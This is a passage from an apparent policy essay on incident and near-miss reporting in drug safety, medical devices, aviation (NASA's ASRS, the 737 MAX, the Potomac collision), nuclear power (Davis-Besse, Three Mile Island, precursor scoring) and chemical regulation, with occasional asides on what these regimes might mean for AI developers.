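Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured what share of adverse drug reactions go unreported. In such a study, researchers look intensively for reactions in a group of patients, for instance in a hospital, and then check how many reached the official reporting system. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, meaning that about 6 in every 100 reactions reached the authorities. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%.

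In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Across 19 studies of particular drugs and the serious reactions linked to them, it was 85%.

These figures are twenty years old, and more recent work has not clearly replaced them. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review of the causes of under-reporting. The earlier review had found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals knew and believed about reporting.

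A regulator cannot reliably estimate the true number of cases by scaling up the number of reports. Twenty reports would represent about 110 cases if 82% of cases went unreported, but 1,000 if 98% did. Under-reporting distorts the PRR less, because the ratio would stay the same if doctors reported every reaction to every drug at the same low rate. In practice their reporting rates vary, so the ratio is most useful for deciding what to investigate.

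### Reports that the public could not see

Reports that reach the regulator may still not reach the people who could use them. The FDA also collects reports on medical devices and publishes them in a database called MAUDE, which surgeons, engineers and hospitals consult. From the late 1990s, under an arrangement called alternative summary reporting, it let some manufacturers leave certain injuries and malfunctions out of MAUDE and send the agency periodic spreadsheets instead.

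The FDA had a sensible reason for this. After scandals over under-reporting, companies had begun to send in thousands of reports a month, and about 15 staff had to read them. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, told KFF Health News (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*) that many of the reports were nearly identical and that reviewing them one by one was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet would let reviewers spot a new problem or a sudden rise more quickly. Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said in his *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019) that the agency had granted 108 exemptions since 1997. He said the exemptions covered well-known risks, many already on the product's label.

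But few people outside the agency knew that the other reports existed. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a surgical stapler lock up during an operation to remove an appendix. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

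A surgeon who relied on MAUDE could thus conclude that staplers almost never failed. The arrangement also distorted comparisons between products. A former device-company manager described how a sales representative could print out a rival's public reports while some problems with the representative's own device remained hidden.

The FDA kept reports even from some of its own advisers. In February 2019, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*, officials showed an expert panel 476 adverse events from 2017 involving a type of pelvic mesh. They did not mention nearly 12,000 reports that mesh makers had filed that year under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits. The FDA said those reports lacked the detail needed to judge the mesh's safety, though it later ordered the product off the market.

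KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019, and the FDA ended alternative summary reporting within months. It revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released the old reports on 21 June (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). KFF Health News counts 5.7 million reports, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* gives more than 6 million. The FDA kept a newer scheme that allows summaries of malfunctions, but these summaries are public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries.

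The agency also began a safety review of staplers soon after the story appeared, and in 2021 it tightened its oversight of them. It had held thousands of stapler reports for well over a decade, and one of its officials, Lori Brown, had published an article in 2004 that drew on the hidden data. Unlike the Victorian railway inspectors, the FDA had the power to give orders, but it seems to have used that power on staplers only after the figures became public.

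Published raw counts are easy to misread. Medtronic, a large device maker, reported about 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after losing its exemption. Anyone who looked only at MAUDE might have thought the staples had suddenly become dangerous.

### What reports add to approval

Drug companies have to test a medicine on people before they can sell it, but regulators still need reports, mainly because trials are too small to find rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that even one of them will suffer liver failure is about 26%. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 100 cases. If doctors report only 6% of them, the regulator still gets about six reports, twice the minimum that Evans and colleagues set for a signal. Trials can also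 miss harms because patients in ordinary care may be older or sicker than those in the trial, or take other medicines at the same time.

Reports are much worse at revealing a small increase in something common, such as heart attacks, because few doctors will suspect the drug. To detect such an increase, a regulator needs a large trial or a study of medical records with a proper comparison group. A European Medicines Agency study of its own database, described in Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier*, found that statistical screening of reports caught some problems sooner and worked best alongside trials and manufacturers' regular safety reviews.

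Approval also makes the reports more useful. The trials give the regulator a list of known side effects, which goes on the label. The company can then tell which events are unexpected and must be reported within 15 days. In 1937 the FDA had no such list for Elixir Sulfanilamide, and it had not granted an approval that it could withdraw.

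## Aviation: confidential reports of near misses, from 1974

Drug regulators learn mostly from harm that has already happened. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, because airliners rarely crash and a single crash can kill everyone on board. Since 1976 the United States has run a scheme that lets pilots report their own mistakes without revealing their names to the regulator.

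### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and went down to 1,800 feet before the stretch of the approach where that height was safe. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the Boeing 727 reached 1,800 feet about 40 miles from the airport. It hit the ground some 15 miles further on, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew.

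The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier, narrowly missed the mountaintop and landed safely. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other companies, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. Neither account suggests that United hid the incident.

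### Why NASA runs the scheme

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. On an early report form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. But the FAA also licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules. A pilot who reported a misunderstood clearance would be confessing to the agency that could suspend his licence, with only its promise to protect him.

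The FAA itself recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). In August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports instead. NASA does research on aviation but has no power to discipline pilots. Its researchers designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

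### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot taxis onto a runway without permission because she can't make out a painted marking. She describes what happened in her own words, either online or on a postage-paid paper form. A strip at the top carries her name and contact details.

Two analysts screen the report within five working days. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. The analysts look first for crimes, which NASA refers to the Justice Department and the FAA, and for accidents, which it refers to the NTSB and the FAA. NASA leaves the names on those reports. If the controller has also reported the incident, the analysts combine the two accounts into one record.

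An analyst may then telephone the pilot to ask, for example, whether it was raining or which sign she was looking at. Once NASA has what it needs, it stamps the strip with the date, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It removes anything that might identify her or anyone else she mentioned, and destroys the original report. Her report is confidential while the analysts are working on it and anonymous afterwards. The analysts can therefore ask her questions, which a wholly anonymous scheme would not allow, but nobody can contact her with more questions a year later.

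NASA keeps a basic classification of every report but fully analyses only some, which it adds to a public database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. A report of an unclear marking is evidence of what one pilot saw, so someone else has to check the marking.

If the danger seems real, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. In 2023 it alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the required standards, but that it would repaint and enlarge a cross and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon in the wrong direction. NASA can't order such changes, so an alert works only if the recipient acts on it.

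### The terms of the safe harbour

In its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises pilots who file reports that it will not seek the reports from NASA or use them in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A federal regulation also prohibits such use.

However, the FAA may hear of the same mistake from somebody else, such as a controller who saw it happen. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it will impose neither a fine nor a licence suspension if four conditions hold:

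1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in an earlier enforcement action during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

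The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a timely report about a particular incident, but it does not show what she wrote.

The two protections differ in scope. If a pilot deliberately ignores a rule and then reports it, the FAA can't use the report against him, but he will not avoid a penalty if the FAA finds out independently. A pilot who reports an accident gets neither protection. Anyone designing a safe harbour for AI developers would also have to decide which conduct to exclude.

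The FAA justifies the waiver by saying that filing a report shows a constructive attitude, which will tend to prevent future violations. It gives up some penalties under this arrangement but keeps its power to remove a dangerous pilot. The agency also says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### Accidents are still compulsory to report

The scheme does not replace any duty to report. Separate federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB of every accident and certain serious incidents.

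| | Report to NASA | Notification to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone | The aircraft's operator |
| Trigger | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | Death, serious injury or substantial damage, and listed serious incidents |
| Legal duty | None | Mandatory |
| Deadline | None, but ten days to qualify for the waiver | Immediately, with a written report within ten days of an accident |
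| Names | Removed, except in reports of accidents and crimes | Kept |
| Main use | Alerts, newsletters and research | Investigating the cause |

The listed incidents include a fire in flight, a flight control failure, and some collision warnings that a crew had to obey to avoid a substantial risk of collision. Reporting is therefore compulsory for some near misses, while the voluntary scheme collects the much larger number that fall below those thresholds. This arrangement fits fairly well with Wei and Heim's suggestion that learning and accountability may need separate systems.

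### How much gets reported

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the yearly total was 106,087. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it counted 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of the February reports, while controllers and mechanics sent about 3% each. By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA had used them to issue more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

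NASA credits the scheme with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans distracting activities during critical parts of a flight, and to the origins of the collision-avoidance systems now on airliners. These claims come from the agency that runs the scheme, which concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. But other countries have copied the design, and NASA now runs a similar scheme for American railways.

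The share of near misses that pilots report is also unclear. If a pilot corrects a mistake and tells nobody, there may be no record of it. Collisions with birds and other animals are easier to study because they often leave a carcass or a dent. Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife specialist at the US Department of Agriculture, estimated that 91% of strikes on commercial transport aircraft at airports certified for passenger service were reported in 2009–2013. The figure was 93% for strikes that caused damage, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025).

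That is far better than in medicine, where the median study found that only about 6% of adverse drug reactions reached the authorities. A largely voluntary scheme can therefore achieve high coverage, at least in good conditions. Reporting a bird strike doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake, and people other than pilots can do it. In 2024, airport staff filed 63% of the wildlife reports and pilots filed 18%.

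Coverage was much lower outside the big airports. Dolbeer estimated it at 47% across all civil aviation in 2009–2013, up from 42% in the previous five years, according to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015). Neither estimate applies to ASRS, which deals mostly with human error.

### Why a voluntary count is not a rate

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose 1,000 near misses happen in one year and pilots report 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. After a publicity campaign, near misses fall to 800 but pilots report 40% of them, which gives 320 reports. Reports have risen by 60% even though flying has become safer.

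Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights doesn't correct for changes in reporting, as the figures on wildlife strikes show. At airports certified for passenger service, reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings rose from 12.70 in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, while the rate of strikes that caused damage hardly changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds in the reports also fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people have become better at reporting collisions with small birds, which seldom do damage.

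Counts of damaging strikes are a better guide because people report nearly all of them. Most near misses have no similarly complete count to check the reports against. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, presumably because the pandemic grounded many aircraft, and its figures can't show whether the remaining flights were safer or more dangerous than before. The reports are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are.

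### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Pilots can report only hazards they can notice. Part of the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX came from MCAS, flight-control software that many pilots did not know existed. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

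Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general they did not.

In its final report that year, the House of Representatives' transportation committee identified a more serious omission. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in error, and had judged the result catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result. The committee also found that Boeing had learned in 2017 that a light meant to warn pilots when sensors disagreed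 did not work on most of the aircraft, but told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

Boeing had a financial reason to hide MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the new model without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training. Those officials left MCAS out of their report, and the manuals didn't mention it either. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

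The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same malfunction on the same aircraft, cut power to the system that was moving the nose, and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew did not record everything that had happened, which made the fault harder for engineers to identify. Unlike the warning before TWA 514, this one was not properly passed on even within a single airline.

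Missing information explains only part of what followed. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had already issued instructions to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. But by then 189 people had died. Full disclosure during certification could have prompted a redesign before any airline flew the aircraft.

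Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA when they seek approval for an airliner. The law expressly covers systems that can act on the flight controls without a command from the pilots. Pilots' reports could not have replaced this disclosure, because pilots cannot report that a system is dangerous if they don't know it exists.

### What the FAA did not do near Washington

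On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB examined existing records and published its first results about six weeks later. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when a helicopter and a commercial airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

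Most of these were probably not near misses. Helicopters and airliners often flew near each other around the airport, and controllers allowed pilots to keep apart by sight. But in 85 cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in the period, so this happened about once in every 11,000 flights. These figures came from recorded aircraft positions rather than voluntary reports, so they can be used to calculate a rate.

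The voluntary reports pointed in the same direction. Combining them with FAA data from 2011 to 2024, the NTSB found that at least once a month an airliner's crew received a collision-avoidance instruction to climb or descend because of a helicopter. The investigators had to put together information already in government and industry systems, but did not have to persuade anyone to disclose a secret. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report, describes five separate FAA programmes for reporting safety events and three sources of aircraft position data.

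The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to analyse this information sufficiently or act on it in time. The helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path for airliners, with no procedure to keep the two apart. Some helicopter operators wrongly believed that the route's published height limits would separate them from airliners. The NTSB listed the route first in its statement of probable cause, as AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) reported.

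According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the Army took only a limited part in safety reporting systems and had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not realise that crews routinely flew above the height limit on the route near Washington. Some of the danger there went unreported, but the recorded close encounters were enough to show that the route needed attention.

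The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, on matters including route design, data sharing and safety analysis. Local controllers and other helicopter operators had already raised concerns about where helicopters and airliners came into conflict, but the FAA had not acted on their recommendations.

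## Nuclear power: reporting defects and measuring how close an event came to disaster, from 1974

In the 1970s American nuclear regulators made a mistake similar to the FAA's near Washington, when an event at one reactor showed almost exactly how another would be wrecked eighteen months later. After the second accident, they set up an office to study event reports and began to calculate how likely each serious event had been to damage a reactor core. Congress had already required the industry to report hazards as well as events.

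### Reporting a defect before anything goes wrong

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 206 of the Act, which Virginia Tech's *Noncompliance* reprints, applies to directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own, run or supply parts for a nuclear facility. If they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", they must notify the NRC immediately, even if nothing has gone wrong, unless they know that the NRC has already been adequately informed.

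The NRC filled in the details in 1977, in a regulation known as Part 21. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) defines a substantial safety hazard as a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of the public. Suppose a manufacturer finds that it used the wrong steel in a batch of valves for emergency cooling systems. Under the current text:

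1. The firm has 60 days to work out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within the 60 days.
2. If the fault could create such a hazard, the firm must make sure that a director or responsible officer knows within five working days.
3. The officer must notify the NRC within two days, by fax or telephone, and in writing within 30 days.

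The written report must give the number and location of the valves in use or on order, so the NRC can trace the fault to other plants. A manufacturer that cannot judge the danger itself must tell its customers within five working days so that they can assess it. Suppliers of ordinary commercial parts are exempt, but whoever certifies such a part for nuclear use becomes responsible for reporting its defects.

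In practice, "immediately" can therefore mean about ten weeks. The 60 days also don't start until someone completes the document that first identifies the fault, which is how the regulation defines discovery. An engineer could worry about a valve for months before then. But the firm must evaluate the faults it finds, keep the evaluations for at least five years and let inspectors see them. That partly answers Wagner's worry about firms that prefer not to know, although it covers only faults the firm notices.

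An officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC is personally liable to a civil penalty. NRC (2026) kept the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. A wilful violation can also be a crime. An officer can hardly be punished for failing to report a problem he didn't know about, so the five-day deadline for informing him is important.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

In September 1977 the new Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, was still working up to full power. Its Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) reactor was nearly identical to the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to Devanney's *A Little Background*. Water passes through the core of such a reactor at about 150 atmospheres, which keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer holds a cushion of steam above the water, and a relief valve at the top lets steam out if the pressure rises too high.

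On 24 September the plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's own water. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, but the shift supervisor recalled that it then stayed open (Derivan, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, which compares the event with Three Mile Island). The reactor was leaking through the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The operators' gauge measured the level in the pressurizer, so it showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it.

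B&W's customers trained their operators not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a sudden change in pressure could damage the pipes. The Davis-Besse crew therefore shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about twenty minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor was unharmed. It had been running at only 9% of full power with nearly new fuel, which gave off little heat after the shutdown.

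Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who looked into the event, saw that it could have been worse, and on 1 November he wrote to colleagues suggesting that the company tell its customers when to keep the emergency pumps running. A colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in two memos in February 1978, warning that at full power the same mistake could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. But another department worried that Dunn's advice would fill the pressurizer, and in August it asked for that question to be settled. B&W had still sent its customers no new instructions by March 1979.

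People outside B&W saw parts of the problem too. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had worked out that the pressurizer gauge could mislead operators during a small leak, and B&W received his analysis in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent months pressing his own agency about Davis-Besse and finally met two of its commissioners on 22 March 1979.

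### Three Mile Island, 1979

Six days later, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater while running at nearly full power. The relief valve opened and stuck. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the pressurizer gauge again showed plenty of water. The operators cut back the emergency pumps and took more than two hours to close the second valve, and about half the core melted.

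The accident released little radiation, but the historian J. Samuel Walker calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation in his book *Three Mile Island*. By July newspapers were reporting that B&W's internal analyses could have prevented the accident or made it much less serious. NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* records that the agency's staff were asked whether they agreed.

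Part 21 was in force when Dunn wrote his memos, but B&W treated the matter as a question of what to advise customers and did not report it to the NRC. Although the company had obvious reasons not to announce that its reactors were easy to misread, the memos look more like a slow argument between departments than concealment, so the case seems quite different from Boeing's conduct over MCAS. The law put the duty to report on senior officers, but the engineers who understood the danger worked several levels below them.

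### Turner and Perrow on whether warnings help

The British sociologist Barry Turner had described this kind of failure a year before the accident. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied official reports on British accidents, including the 1966 slide of colliery waste that buried a school at Aberfan. He argued that disasters have an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events build up that contradict what people believe about the danger. Nobody connects these events because the information is scattered, managers dismiss complaints from outsiders, or everyone is focused on another hazard.

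All of this fits Davis-Besse, where everyone was watching for a full pressurizer. If Turner is right, reporting is valuable because there is usually time to act on a warning. But the reports have to reach someone who can compare events at different plants and who doesn't share the beliefs that led the first group to ignore the warnings. Sending B&W's training staff more reports would probably have achieved little.

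Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, was more pessimistic. He wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the president's commission on the accident and developed it into *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see. Some are also tightly coupled, so that one failure leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene. In a system with both properties, some accidents are unavoidable however careful people are. He called them normal because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device.

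On this view, reports about individual failures can never cover in advance all the ways failures can combine. A warning such as Dunn's also stands out mainly once people know which of many memos mattered. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that poor management explains the accident better than Perrow's theory does, partly because the company had failed to learn from earlier warnings. That seems right, since much the same sequence of events had already happened and engineers had explained it. But it doesn't refute Perrow's more general claim, because other accidents may have no such precedent. If so, reporting could prevent some accidents but not all, and a regulator would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

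### The repairs

The NRC had plenty of event reports before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1979, six months after the accident, its advisory committee on reactor safeguards produced a review of the reports that plants had filed from 1976 to 1978. The agency sent this review to a member of the public who had asked about earlier accidents (NRC, 1980).

An inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin concluded that both the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). The NRC set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, separate from the staff who licensed reactors, and chose Michelson as its first director. When the commissioners moved part of the office's work to the research office in 1998, they insisted that the analysis stay independent of licensing.

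The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO circulates lessons from events at one plant to the others, and sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect and rate each plant. It keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the companies' chief executives. After Three Mile Island, each company had reason to fear that an accident at another company's plant would shut its own plants too, a shared risk reflected in the title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). This gave the companies a reason to share safety lessons, unlike the firms in Coglianese's game, which did best if they all kept quiet.

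Private pressure was not always enough. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. It got the company's directors to change the top leadership only after the shutdown.

The NRC also rewrote its rules on event reports. In 1980 it began requiring operators to give prompt notice by telephone, and in 1983 it issued the two basic rules that operators have followed since. Section 50.72 of its regulations covers the telephone notice. Under deadlines that took effect in 2001, an operator has one hour to report a declared emergency, four hours for events such as an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours for less urgent ones, such as finding that an important safety barrier has seriously deteriorated. The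 NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) shows that the agency publishes these notices almost every working day.

Section 50.73 requires a written licensee event report, due within 60 days under the same revision. The operator must explain what happened, why, and what it will do about it. Operators must report, among other things, any condition that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if the system was not needed at the time. For an operating plant, properly evaluating defects and reporting them under these rules also satisfies Part 21.

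### Calculating the chance of core damage

Anyone reading event reports has to decide which ones matter. In 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis recommended analysing possible precursors to reactor accidents with the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which had estimated how likely such accidents were. After Three Mile Island, the NRC took up the idea and created the Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

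Analysts enter the equipment failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid, and one of its emergency cooling systems turns out to be broken. Two barriers now stand between the plant and core damage. One fails 1 time in 100 and the other 1 time in 20. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

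0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000

Both barriers work this time, and nobody is hurt. The score means that if the same situation arose 10,000 times, about five would end in core damage.

Now suppose that both barriers need the same supply of cooling water, and that half the failures of the first barrier happen because the supply fails. In those cases the second barrier always fails too. In the other half, it still has about a 5% chance of failing.

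0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.01 × 0.525 = 0.00525, or about 5 in 1,000

The shared cause makes core damage about ten times as likely, even though each barrier alone is nearly as reliable as before. Engineers who tested the barriers separately might never notice the added risk. Perrow's argument applies here because the model can include only connections that somebody has thought of. The NRC does use real events to correct its models, including how they treat shared causes.

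Many reports describe broken equipment that nobody needed at the time. For these, the NRC calculates how much the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a plant's chance of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 a year, and 5 in 100,000 without a certain diesel generator, then a generator that is broken for three months adds:

(0.00005 − 0.00001) × 0.25 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

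How long a fault lasted matters as much as how serious it was, and analysts often have to infer it. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, they may conclude that it would not have worked at any time since its last successful test. They also check whether anything else was out of service during that period. If the plant's other generator was down for five days of maintenance, those days were much more dangerous than the rest.

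Analysts find most such overlaps by reading the plant's other event reports, going back no more than a year. But plants usually don't have to file a report when one unit fails in a system that has several, so inspectors and other NRC staff have to supply some of the missing information. The method also depends on a detailed model of each plant's defences. Whether AI near misses could be scored this way is a separate question.

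### Thresholds and recent results

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out three thresholds.

| Chance of core damage | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor | South Texas 1 lost outside power in July 2024: 4 in 1,000,000 |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor | The storm above, with independent barriers: 5 in 10,000 |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, reported to Congress | Davis-Besse, 2002: 6 in 1,000 |

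For events that shut down a reactor, the lowest threshold can be higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't count.

Operators issued 165 event reports in 2024, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An initial screening removed 141, and analysts identified nine precursors among the remaining 24. The NRC added a tenth, a failed generator test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which was found through an inspection and had no event report. Two of the ten results were still preliminary.

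The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. It found no rising trend and took this as a sign that its oversight was working. That conclusion is reasonable but incomplete, because two of the 74, both of which began with a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator that only counted precursors would learn little about the danger, since one severe event can carry more risk than dozens of minor ones. Precursors involving emergency diesel generators have become more frequent. There were 16 in the last three years of the period, equalling the programme's record, although the NRC found no statistically significant trend over the decade.

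Significant precursors are much rarer. The NRC includes them in its annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, and NRC (2026) recorded no abnormal occurrences at power plants in fiscal year 2025.

### Davis-Besse again

Davis-Besse appears twice among the significant precursors since 1985. In June 1985 it lost its main feedwater again, an operator's error cut off the emergency supply, and the relief valve failed to close properly. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100. This time the crew closed the second valve and restored the water. The following year, the relief valve at Turkey Point in Florida stuck open, and the crew also closed the second valve. By then, operators seem to have learned to recognise the kind of leak that crews had misdiagnosed in the 1970s.

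By 2001, inspectors had found cracks at plants similar to Davis-Besse in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the reactor's lid. NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by 31 December 2001, according to a report published by the campaign group NIRS. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Workers then found that boric acid from a leak had corroded a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's water.

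The NRC's score of 6 in 1,000 covers this damage together with other faults found at the plant around the same time. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

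## Industrial chemicals: the duty to report evidence of risk, from 1976

In 1976 Congress required American chemical firms to report evidence that a substance might be dangerous, even if the product had no fault and nobody had fallen ill. Nuclear suppliers have to report faults, such as a valve made of the wrong steel, but reporting faults would not be enough for chemicals, because a chemical can be exactly what its maker intended and still cause cancer twenty years after someone breathes it in.

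Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write in the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* that this duty arose because manufacturers had not promptly disclosed the dangers of their chemicals. The officials cite vinyl chloride, a gas that is used to make PVC plastic and that caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

### What section 8(e) requires

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. That person must "immediately inform" the EPA unless they know the agency has already been adequately informed. The EPA explained these terms in guidance in 1978 and again in 2003, but says the guidance, unlike the duty itself, is not binding.

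Suppose a paint company pays a laboratory to feed a new solvent to rats. Before the study ends, the laboratory calls the company's toxicologist to say that 12 of the 50 treated rats have tumours, compared with 2 of the 50 untreated rats. Most of the tumours are benign, and the company hasn't sold any of the solvent yet.

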